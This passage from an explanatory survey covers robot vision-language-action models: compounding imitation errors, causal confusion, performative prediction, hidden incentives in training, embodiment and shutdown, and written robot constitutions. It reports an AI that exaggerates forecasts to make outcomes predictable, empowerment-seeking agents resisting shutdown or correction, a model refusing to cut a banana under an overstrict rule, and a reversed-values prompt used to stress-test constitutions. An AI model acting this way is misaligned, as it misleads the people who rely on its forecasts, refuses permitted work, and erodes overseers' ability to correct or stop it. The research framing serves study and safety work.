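The last condition does not prevent the problem. The proof uses two machines and two demonstrators, each of whom can keep their own machine steady but not the other's. The learner can't tell from the recordings which machine it has. Sending no commands would be safe on both machines but wouldn't imitate either demonstrator. A smooth policy that does imitate them makes one of the machines unstable. In a simulation of such a task, even random commands eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

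Some common practices in robotics fall outside these conditions. In the same simulation, a diffusion policy, which like flow matching turns random noise into an action, did better than plain behaviour cloning, and carrying out actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can also prevent the growth. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show that long enough chunks keep a policy stable if the machine is stable without feedback. For other machines, they recommend adding noise to some demonstrations, so that the recordings show people recovering from small errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the machine may be unstable, as a humanoid standing on two legs is, no method that learns only from ordinary expert recordings can avoid exponential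 growth.

This gives developers a reason to keep chunks long, even though a long chunk leaves the robot acting on an old image. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) varied how many actions VLAs carried out between observations. In SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, every configuration performed worst with the fewest actions between observations, so observing more often doesn't necessarily improve performance.

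### Copying the wrong cue

Sometimes a policy learns to rely on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same videos. One sees the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the other has the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well. On the road, the first network brakes only when the light is on, which now happens only if the network itself is braking.

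In a case like this, extra information makes driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment that compared two policies, one of which also received the car's recent path. That policy predicted held-out recordings better than the other, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average).

Their remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that they had shown this only in simplified settings, with the misleading cue added on purpose. It focuses on one very common cue, the policy's own previous action. A policy that relies on this cue tends to repeat whatever it just did.

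Newer policies can have the opposite fault. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well each action could be predicted from the one before. Compared with the demonstrators' actions, those of older policies that output a single best action were more predictable, while those of diffusion policies were much less so. Training the diffusion policies to predict past actions as well as future ones, a method called past-token prediction, tripled the average success rate of policies with long histories.

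That fix doesn't work everywhere. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tested a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory, including a search for a key in six drawers. They compared policies that received only the current images, a series of past images, the same series with past-token prediction, or a few key moments that a vision-language model had picked out. The success rates were:

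| Task | Current images | Past images | Past images with past-token prediction | Key moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in the drawers | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap a mug in a coffee machine | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Take apart and rebuild a stacking puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

Without memory, the robot sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. With a series of past images, it sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows when its hand was empty, as if replaying a demonstration. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to the recordings containing very few of the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. In a simulated task, they trained a policy to track exactly the fact it needed, the number of buttons it had pressed. Its accuracy improved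 on new expert recordings but fell from 86% to 18% on its own runs, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

More varied data may solve much of this. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, note that many leading VLAs still act on the current observation alone. They gave one of Physical Intelligence's models up to 54 seconds of past images and a written summary of earlier events, which let it handle tasks lasting up to 15 minutes. The model performed well without special training against copying, perhaps because its training data was large and diverse. The data also included robots' own runs and human corrections. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that with enough demonstrations of the mug task, the policy that used a plain series of past images matched the one that used key moments.

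The scene itself can also be the misleading cue. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that π0.5 still completed 51.7% of a benchmark's tasks when the instruction was removed.

### Corrections in current VLAs

Developers now collect corrective data for large VLAs much as in DAgger, except that a person usually takes over the robot instead of labelling every step. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes while an operator watches some of the runs and steps in when needed. The model trains on the operator's actions as good examples and also on the robot's own attempts, with a second network estimating which actions brought the task closer to success. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

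Amin and colleagues found that corrections were not enough by themselves, contrary to what the theory suggests. Operators disrupt the task when they take over, they don't always make equally good corrections, and their corrections do little to improve things like speed.

Retraining a large model after every round of corrections is also slow. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and trains a small module that adds a correction to each of the model's actions. The module learns the difference between the operator's action and the model's. Guo and colleagues prove that showing the module the model's action turns the task back into ordinary behaviour cloning, because the module can cancel that action and then has to learn the operator's whole movement from a handful of examples. When they withheld the model's action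 from the module, two hours of human data raised π0.5's success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. This beat a version of DAgger that retrained the policy on the operator's takeovers.

### The hundredth step

These errors limit what a prompt can do. At the first step, a policy's input is the instruction and a scene that people arranged. By the hundredth step, the instruction is the same, but much of what the cameras show results from the policy's own actions.

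Douglas and colleagues point out that a model trained on many demonstrators can also use its past actions as evidence of what kind of person is acting. Suppose the instruction "clear the table carefully" makes a careful demonstrator nine times as likely as a careless one. The robot's motors are slightly imprecise, so a careless person would be 1.1 times as likely as a careful one to make each of its movements. If the model treats every movement as separate evidence, the odds of a careful demonstrator after t steps are 9 / 1.1ᵗ. They fall below even after 24 steps, and after 100 steps they are about 1,500 to 1 in favour of a careless one. The word "carefully" is still in the prompt, but the model now predicts what a careless person would do. A policy without memory has less of this evidence, though a crooked stack of plates in the current image could have a similar effect.

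A good response to a prompt at the start of a task is therefore weak evidence about how the robot will behave later. Developers have to test whole tasks, including ones that start from the unusual situations a robot can get itself into. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* shows how much an ordinary test can miss. Two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, succeeded about 98% of the time from the standard starting positions of a simulated benchmark. When the objects started in other positions, from which a third VLA usually succeeded, π0.5 succeeded 89.5% of the time and X-VLA 22.1%.

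## Whether acting gives a predictor aims of its own

A robot that mistakes its own guess for evidence can make errors, such as searching the wrong drawer. Some researchers expect that feedback between actions and observations could also give a model an aim of its own. If a model learns to predict what it will observe, and its outputs change what it observes, it might start changing the world to make its predictions come true. Nobody would have given the robot this aim, and rewording its instructions wouldn't remove it.

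### Two ways to reduce prediction error

The idea comes from active inference, a theory in neuroscience and cognitive science that living things constantly reduce the difference between the sensations they predict and the ones they get. According to a 2026 review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, they can do this by revising their model, which is perception, or by changing the world, which is action. In this theory, a bodily need works like a prediction that evidence can't revise. An animal's brain keeps predicting a body temperature of about 37 degrees, so a cold animal shivers until the prediction is right again.

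Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, apply this theory to language models. Pre-training resembles perception, because it adjusts the model to fit the text. The model's outputs are its actions. People publish them, carry out the plans in them, feed them into other software and pick up ideas from them, and some of the results end up as text on the internet. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the main thing these models lack is a tight loop from action back to perception. In 2023, developers trained a new generation of a model about once a year, and the effects of the old model's outputs mostly didn't reach the new one. The paper describes three ways this could change:

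1. A model's outputs end up on the internet, and developers train the next model on them.
2. Developers fine-tune later versions of a model on records of its conversations with users.
3. The model learns continuously, with its outputs and users' responses updating its weights directly.

Each loop is tighter than the one before it, with less time between action and training, more weights shared between successive versions, and a larger share of training data coming from interactions with the model. Kulveit and colleagues predict that tighter loops will make models more aware of themselves, much as a person watching dozens of security cameras could find their own picture by waving a hand. They also predict that models will develop a drive to change the world, even if no developer tries to produce one. Both predictions follow from the theory, and the paper does not test them experimentally.

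A robot's actions can change the world, and with it the data used to train later models, without giving those models aims of their own. Suppose a kitchen robot happens to put the plates on the left-hand shelf, and the family starts doing the same. Developers then train the next version of the robot's model on recordings from the kitchen. Predicting "left" now gets a low loss, partly because the previous version's habit made "left" correct. If the robot had started with the right-hand shelf, the same process would have favoured "right".

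A robot's cameras show the results of its actions almost at once, but the model's weights stay the same while the robot works, so this feedback alone doesn't close the loop Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. A VLA that learns by behaviour cloning also fits the theory poorly. It predicts what a demonstrator would do rather than what its cameras will show, so its training loss contains no sensory error that it could reduce by acting. World-action models fit the theory better because they predict future images and actions together.

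Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, see a deeper difference between organisms and generative AI. A living thing learns its model of the world by controlling the sensory consequences of its actions. These interactions keep it alive and constantly test the model, whereas generative AI learns passively. They argue that genuine understanding depends on such contact with the world. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference may mostly disappear as the loop between a model's actions and its perception of their effects tightens.

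Training through a robot may remove only half of the contrast between language models and organisms. A robot that trains on its own attempts learns from the consequences of its actions. But *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025) restates the contrast and adds that organisms learn while surviving and act to satisfy needs. The robot has nothing like an animal's fixed expectation of warmth. If reducing prediction error were its only aim, it would favour whatever is easiest to predict, such as a kitchen where nobody moves.

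### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Hubinger and colleagues also worry that a predictor could push the world towards states that are easier to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* mostly assumes a myopic predictor, which makes each output the best prediction it can and never picks an early output to make later ones easier. Training on historical data gives a model no reason to take its own influence into account, but doesn't teach it to ignore that influence. What the model does once people start acting on its predictions therefore depends on how it generalises.

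Myopia doesn't settle whether a predictor has aims of its own, because even a single forecast can affect its own outcome. A forecast that the stock market will fall may cause people to sell, which makes the market fall. Hubinger and colleagues point out that predictable worlds are often bad ones, since a world is easier to predict if the people in it are dead.

A small example shows how accuracy can come apart from honesty. Every morning the kitchen robot displays the probability *p* that the family will finish breakfast by eight. A high number makes them hurry and a low one makes them dawdle, so the true probability is

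q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

Only one forecast is self-consistent, meaning that the announced probability equals the true one. Setting p = 0.2 + 0.6p gives p = 0.5. Now suppose the robot's score is the log loss, which is −ln p if the family finishes in time and −ln(1 − p) if they don't. The average loss is

L(p) = −q(p) ln p − (1 − q(p)) ln(1 − p)

| Forecast | How often the family finishes by eight | Average loss |
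|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 62% | 0.679 |
| 0.83 | 70% | 0.665 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.729 |

The loss is lowest when the robot forecasts about 0.83, although the family then finishes in time on only about 70% of mornings. The robot's exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it. The honest forecast of 0.5 has the highest loss of any forecast between about 0.08 and 0.92. A forecast of 0.17 scores exactly as well as 0.83, even though the family is then late on 70% of mornings, because the score rewards predictability regardless of whether the family finishes in time.

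Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the general theory. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about, as when a bank predicts that a borrower will default, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ the loss. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

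PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it brings about:

θ_stable = argmin over θ of E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

Stability is judged with the data held fixed, while optimality includes the model's effect on the data. In the breakfast example, a forecast of 0.5 is stable, and the forecasts near 0.83 and 0.17 are optimal. Neither property implies the other, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that an optimal model need not be the best one for the data it produces. If the family finishes in time on 70% of mornings, a forecast of 0.70 would give a loss of only 0.61, but once the robot announces 0.70, the family finishes in time on only 62% of mornings.

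In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ when the forecast is ½ + θ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. With squared-error loss, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 75%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time.

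#### Where retraining leads

If developers keep retraining a model on the outcomes that followed its last version's forecasts, its forecasts tend to approach the stable one. Suppose the breakfast robot first announces a 0.9 chance that the family will finish in time. The family finishes in time on 74% of mornings, so the next version announces 0.74, and the ones after that 0.64 and 0.59. Each retraining shrinks the distance from the stable forecast, 0.5, by 40%.

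Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with minimum curvature γ) and the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model, meaning that ε < γ/β. Here ε now measures how far the data shift when the parameters change, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the loss also changes by at most *L* per unit of change in the data, the stable and optimal models lie within 2*L*ε/γ of each other.

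Without such conditions, retraining can alternate between versions that warn of a danger and versions that don't. Suppose a parent moves the toddler away whenever the robot warns of a collision. The next version learns from these days without collisions that there is no danger and gives no warning, so the toddler gets hit, and the version after that starts warning again.

The theorem doesn't cover VLAs, because the losses of large neural networks aren't convex in their parameters. It also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data, but a robot's actions can have lasting effects, such as a broken plate, that change the data it collects later.

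Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that a stable model can have a much higher performative risk than the optimal one, and they develop algorithms that minimise performative risk directly. This is sensible when the loss measures how badly an organisation's decisions turn out, but if it measures the accuracy of a forecast that people rely on, such an algorithm would move the breakfast robot from 0.5 to 0.83.

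### When training rewards influence

Whether a trained forecaster ends up at 0.5 or at 0.83 depends on how the training method uses the loss. The slope of the average loss has two parts:

dL/dp = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)) − q′ · ln(p / (1 − p))

The first part corrects the forecast towards the true frequency *q*. The second part is the benefit of changing that frequency, where q′ = 0.6 is the strength of the forecast's influence. Supervised learning treats each outcome as fixed and adjusts the forecast to fit it, so it uses only the first part and settles at 0.5. Reinforcement learning tries different forecasts and strengthens those followed by low loss, so it uses both parts and can move towards 0.83 or 0.17.

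Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this distinction in small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the score, and hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the scoring stays the same.

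In the first test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent didn't exploit this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy in the current round to make the next one easier.

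The second test was a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The learners were supposed to count only the current round, so they should not have cooperated. A simple reinforcement learner didn't, but population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though its settings gave future rewards no weight. Its move was usually the same as its previous one, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the point for having cooperated in the round before.

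Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits a different one. This reduced the behaviour to nearly normal levels in most versions of the two tests, but it didn't work in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made users' interests change faster and further. The simulation was designed so that recommendations change users' interests, so it can't show how large the effect would be on a real news site. But the experiments show that the choice of training method can bring out a previously hidden incentive.

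The lesson applies to robots that learn only by imitation. If a company trains several versions of a policy, tests them in people's homes and keeps the one that scores best, it is doing a slow form of population-based training.

One remedy that Hubinger and colleagues discuss for forecasters is to have the model predict a world in which people ignore its forecast because of a random number generator's output. Similarly, the breakfast robot could leave its screen blank on randomly chosen mornings and learn only from those. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this approach, partly because a model might still take account of other AI systems that predict its output. A robot's movements pose a simpler obstacle, because an action the robot doesn't carry out has no outcome to score.

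### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Several developers now train robots on what happens after deployment. *π*0.6*, the VLA from Amin and colleagues that makes espresso and folds laundry, learns in rounds:

1. Robots attempt a task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Each step costs one point, and failure costs a large number of points.
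3. Software compares the value function's estimates before and after a stretch of actions. Suppose the estimate was 100 remaining steps, and ten steps later it is 80. The actions did the work of 20 steps in 10, so their advantage is +10. If the advantage is above a threshold, the software adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the training example, and otherwise "Advantage: negative".
4. The policy learns to predict the actions, with this text as part of its input. When the robot works, the input says "Advantage: positive".

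The policy is still a predictive model, and the text conditions it much as a prompt would. But because this text refers to consequences, the policy now predicts the kind of actions that brought success closer. In this sense, acting has given the predictor the aim that the developers scored, which is to finish quickly with a passing label.

Such an aim can be narrow. In one experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

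This score does not reward the robot for making its surroundings predictable. The value function is a performative predictor because its estimates determine which actions the policy learns to favour, which changes the outcomes it must predict in the next round. However, it learns by fitting outcomes that have already happened, so its training uses only the part of the slope that corrects its estimates.

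#### Imitation with a filter

Imitation learning can also reward influence, because it overlaps with reinforcement learning. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots share one policy and learn by imitating their own successful attempts. People label attempts as pass or fail and reset the scene. The policy doesn't imitate failed attempts, but the software uses them to select which parts of the successful ones to practise most.

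Let *J* be the policy's probability of success. Averaged over successful attempts τ, the direction in which imitation pushes the parameters is

E[ ∇ log π(τ) | success ] = ∇J / J

Training a policy to imitate its successful attempts moves it in the direction that raises the probability of success fastest, so it is a form of reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot reaches for a mug from the left or the right equally often, and the left approach works 90% of the time and the right 60%. Among the successful attempts, 60% are from the left (0.45 out of 0.75), so a policy that imitates them will choose the left 60% of the time. After two more rounds, it will choose the left 77% of the time. If it had imitated all its attempts, it would have stayed at 50%.

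The proof in *Learning from Fleet Experience* assumes that the attempts come from the current policy and that each update is small. The real system also uses older attempts, but it still reached success rates of 93.3 to 99.2% on five tasks, measured on robots that had contributed no training data. On one of the tasks, packaging phones, the rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3%.

What a robot learns to bring about depends on which attempts its developer keeps for training. Suppose the developer tried to discard bad data by keeping only the attempts in which a world-action model's predicted video matched what the cameras later showed. Training on those attempts would favour actions that make the robot's surroundings easier to predict, such as shutting the kitchen door to keep a toddler out.

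| Training method | What an update favours |
|---|---|
| Imitating human demonstrations | What the demonstrators did |
| Imitating all of the robot's own attempts | What the robot already does |
| Imitating successful attempts, as in *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Actions that lead to a passing label |
| Marking actions by their advantage, as Amin and colleagues do | Actions that lead to a passing label sooner |
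| Keeping whichever version predicts best in use | Accurate predictions, including those the version caused to come true |

#### How tight the loop has become

Amin and colleagues collect a batch of attempts, retrain the model on all the data accumulated so far, and repeat. They start each round of training from the original pre-trained model rather than the previous version's weights, because they found that this helps to avoid drift over several rounds.

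*SOP* (2026), from the company AgiBot, describes a much shorter loop between acting and training. Robots upload each attempt when it ends, and a central computer trains the model continuously. New weights usually reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and the robots switch to them between attempts. For each task, between 20 and 80% of the training examples come from the robots' recent experience. This is close to the continuous learning that Kulveit and colleagues described. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes another system, which uses reinforcement learning on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. A single policy averaged a 95% success rate on eight tasks.

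Tight loops have evidently made these robots better at their tasks. That they also produce a drive towards predictability is still a conjecture. Success rates couldn't reveal such a drive, and neither could AgiBot's 36-hour run, in which robots folded laundry and assembled boxes without getting worse. A direct test would give a robot a way to make its later attempts easier that also makes it do worse on the current one, as Krueger and colleagues did in simulation.

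For now, the way developers define an attempt gives some protection. In Amin and colleagues' system, the score covers a single attempt and people then reset the scene, so a robot gains nothing by leaving the plates where they will be convenient tomorrow. Nobody resets a home kitchen, so there today's arrangement does affect tomorrow's score. The training method might still ignore that effect, but Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning runs show that giving the future no weight doesn't guarantee that it will. Context swapping would help little in a fleet that shares one policy, because the robot that takes over a kitchen runs the same policy as the one that arranged it.

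Faster updates also leave less time for testing. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that updating in batches lets developers test each new policy independently before the next round. If new weights arrive every few seconds, developers have no time for such a test unless they hold some versions back. *Physical AI* also warns that a policy trained inside a world model may exploit the model's mistakes to get a high score that it couldn't get in reality.

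### A body as a source of care

The robots described so far have no needs of their own. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, consider this a weakness. They argue that a robot with something to lose could come to care about others, and that its behaviour would be easier for people to understand. Their argument uses these terms:

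- A *terminal state* is one that no action can lead out of, and a *mortal* agent is one that can end up in such a state.
- *Integrity* is an agent's ability to stay out of terminal states.
- *Vulnerability* is the extent to which changes to its sensors, motors or policy make a terminal state more likely.
- *Empowerment* is how much influence its actions have on future states, together with how accurately it can predict what it will observe after acting.

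The usual measure of influence is the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about the next state, max I(A; S′). If a robot can reliably bring about any of four states, this is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If its battery is dead, every choice leads to the same state, so the measure is 0 bits.

The argument starts from an agent that has to work to preserve itself because it is vulnerable and mortal. It can't foresee every danger, so its best long-term strategy is to maximise its empowerment, which means keeping many options open. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, and cooperation usually widens them for everyone, so the agent benefits from keeping others safe and able to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that a mortal agent is part of the world it models and controls its own body only imperfectly, so the boundary between itself and its surroundings isn't fixed. It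 may therefore come to treat partners who coordinate with it reliably as part of itself.

They also expect such an agent to be careful. Unscrewing the lid of a glass jar is easy to reverse, but smashing the jar isn't. An agent that has learned how irreversible actions limit its later options should avoid drastic ones, which would be useful for a robot working around small children and knives.

The paper reports no experiments, and the simulations it cites give limited support. In one, two agents each had to keep an internal variable in balance to survive. Observing its partner's condition wasn't enough to make an agent help; it helped only when its own drive included the partner's deviation from balance. In another simulation, an agent that maximises the variety of its future states and actions gave up some of its own freedom so that a "pet" could move about more, when the states it counted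 included the pet's. In both cases, a designer had put the partner's or pet's condition into the quantity that the agent maximised. The results suggest that this can produce helpful behaviour, but they don't show that a fragile body produces it on its own.

The toddler is a difficult case for the rest of the argument. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect an agent's care to extend to coordinated, reliable partners who share its future. A toddler is unreliable, can't repair a robot and makes the kitchen harder to predict. Keeping the child out might be better for the robot's own empowerment. Increasing the toddler's empowerment also isn't the same as looking after the toddler, since being able to reach the bread knife gives a child more options but puts the child in danger.

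A stake in survival also conflicts with accepting shutdown. By these definitions, a terminal state has zero empowerment, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a strong reason to avoid being switched off for good. A pause is less of a threat if the agent's model of the world includes being switched on again, but it still removes some of the agent's options in the meantime. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but argue that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction more readily because they share some human priorities. They do not test this argument, and the danger follows much more directly from their definitions than the benefit does.

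*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) suggests that active inference could give an artificial agent norms of its own. It also considers the objection that a model of autonomy may not be autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent. Similarly, a robot might only be able to imitate a drive to survive. This matters for whether the robot has interests, but much less for whether people can stop it, because a robot that only imitates the drive might still move out of reach of the person trying to switch it off.

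Today's VLAs have bodies that wear out and break, but the training methods described here don't give them a stake in survival. In Amin and colleagues' system, a damaged gripper lowers the score only if it slows the task or causes it to fail.

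## Telling the robot what to do and what to avoid

A vision-language-action model (VLA) has to choose a number for every detail of a movement that the instruction leaves out, whereas a chatbot can answer a vague request vaguely. For example, someone who says "clear the table" doesn't mention how hard to grip the mug, but the robot's fingers have to close with some particular force.

### What "clear the table" leaves open

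In the kitchen, the missing details include:

- **Force.** A grip that holds a wet ceramic plate would crush a paper cup.
- **Speed.** An arm can safely move faster in an empty kitchen than beside a toddler.
- **Rubbish.** The half slice of toast may be someone's breakfast, and the tablets are medicine.
- **People nearby.** The edge of the worktop is a reasonable place for a bread knife if only adults are around.

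Behaviour cloning fills these gaps with what demonstrators did, which is more useful for gripping mugs than for working near toddlers. A longer instruction helps only if the model has learned how the extra words should change the robot's movements. "Slowly" could mean 10 or 50 centimetres a second. The right action also depends on the setting. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of picking up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table, which may be right for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

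### Written rules

Developers can put some of what an instruction omits into standing rules. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, introduced a "robot constitution", a list of rules in plain English that goes into a language model's prompt. They needed one because their robots chose their own tasks. Over seven months, 53 robots in four office buildings made about 77,000 attempts, and one person usually supervised three to five robots. Each attempt had four steps:

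1. A vision-language model describes the scene and names some of the objects in it.
2. A language model receives the description and the rules, and proposes tasks.
3. A language model checks each task against the rules, then either picks a method for carrying it out or rejects it with a reason.
4. The robot attempts one of the accepted tasks.

Three of the rules adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Under these rules, a robot may not injure a human, must protect itself, and must obey orders, in that order of priority. Asimov put obedience before self-protection, but Ahn and colleagues swapped the two because people might ask for tasks that would endanger the robots. They also dropped Asimov's clause against letting a human come to harm through inaction. Other rules forbid tasks that involve living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment.

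These rules would stop the kitchen robot from touching the bread knife. It would clear the plates but leave the knife on the table near a toddler. Without the clause about inaction, this would not violate the rules.

The rules made a large difference in five scenes that the researchers had set up with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Without rules, 18% of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. This rose to 70% with rules in the prompt that proposes tasks, and to 83% with rules in the checking step as well. In ordinary scenes, where the first prompt already contained the rules, 88% of proposals were acceptable, and the check raised this to 93%. But the check missed 14 of 31 unsuitable tasks and rejected 28 acceptable ones. Ahn and colleagues therefore also used safeguards outside the prompt. Their robots paused if the force on a joint passed a threshold, and a person had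 to keep them in sight unless a barrier surrounded their workspace.

#### Generating rules from data

People had to think of AutoRT's rules themselves. Sermanet and colleagues generate rules automatically, starting from ordinary pictures of homes and offices:

1. A vision-language model suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator draws it.
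2. The vision-language model invents a role for the robot, several good and bad instructions, and rules that would prevent the bad ones.
3. Software goes through the rules and keeps each new one only if the list doesn't already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict.
4. A language model looks for a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, then amends the rule. It can repeat this many times.
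5. People review the list and edit it.

For example, a strict ban on injuring humans would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so an amended rule requires it to minimise harm instead.

To test such rules, Sermanet and colleagues built the first ASIMOV datasets. One set pairs images with instructions. Another uses accident reports from about 100 US hospitals to generate written situations, such as a woman about to stand on a chair to reach a shelf. A third contains ethical dilemmas. The model has to decide whether an instruction violates its constitution, and its score is how often it agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues also ran the test with a prompt that told the model to reverse its own sense of good and bad but still follow its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is now several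 generations old:

| Constitution | Normal prompt | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

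The best average, 84.3%, is due in large part to the reversed prompt. Under normal conditions, the same rules improved on no constitution by only about four percentage points. That comparison is also uneven, because a model without a constitution has to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction is undesirable. Detailed rules seem most useful when the model's own judgement is unreliable. Amending improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse. The best constitution is also about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, which slows the model down and makes the rules hard for people to check.

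Rules can also be too strict. In a live test over video, the model objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. A kitchen robot that reasoned the same way might refuse to touch plates. ASIMOV tests only the model's answers, so a high score doesn't show that a robot would move safely.

### Limits that depend on the body

Different robots can share a rule against hurting people, but a weight limit has to suit the particular robot. AutoRT's robots had one arm, and their constitution barred them from lifting anything heavier than a book or attempting tasks that needed two arms. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and must use both for 10 to 20 kilograms. The paper also lists limits involving the shape of the gripper, the space the robot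 may move in, the temperatures it can withstand and the materials it may handle.

The same instruction therefore requires different plans for different robots. If the four plates weigh 2 kilograms together, this robot can carry them in one hand, while a robot that can lift only 1 kilogram has to make at least two trips. A single weight limit is a simplification, because the load on a joint also depends on how far the arm reaches. The turning force is mass × gravity × distance, so holding the plates 0.8 metres from the shoulder takes about 16 newton-metres, twice as much as at 0.4 metres.

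A model that has been given limits still has to judge which objects meet them, and a camera can't measure some properties, such as weight. When Jindal and colleagues asked models to point to objects in a picture that met a stated limit, every leading model broke the limit in at least 30% of cases. They then trained an embodied reasoning model on just 200 examples to list the objects, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and point only to the allowed ones. Next, they used reinforcement learning to penalise it for pointing to forbidden objects. The trained model broke the limits less often than the others, and its written reasoning was half as long.

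If a sensor can directly measure whether a limit has been reached, the robot doesn't need to depend on the model's judgement to enforce it. AutoRT's force threshold, for example, applied regardless of what the language model decided.

### Whether VLAs follow their instructions

All these rules assume that words affect what the robot does. Researchers have tested this for VLAs mainly with LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. The standard version is a weak test. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that its test tasks differ from its training tasks only in tiny changes to where objects start, so a model can do well from memory.

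In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 10,030 variations of the LIBERO benchmark's tasks. They changed the layout of the objects, the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image quality. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera position changed, to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose, and to 61.0% when the instruction was reworded. Across ten models, rewording caused the second-smallest average drop of the seven kinds of change.

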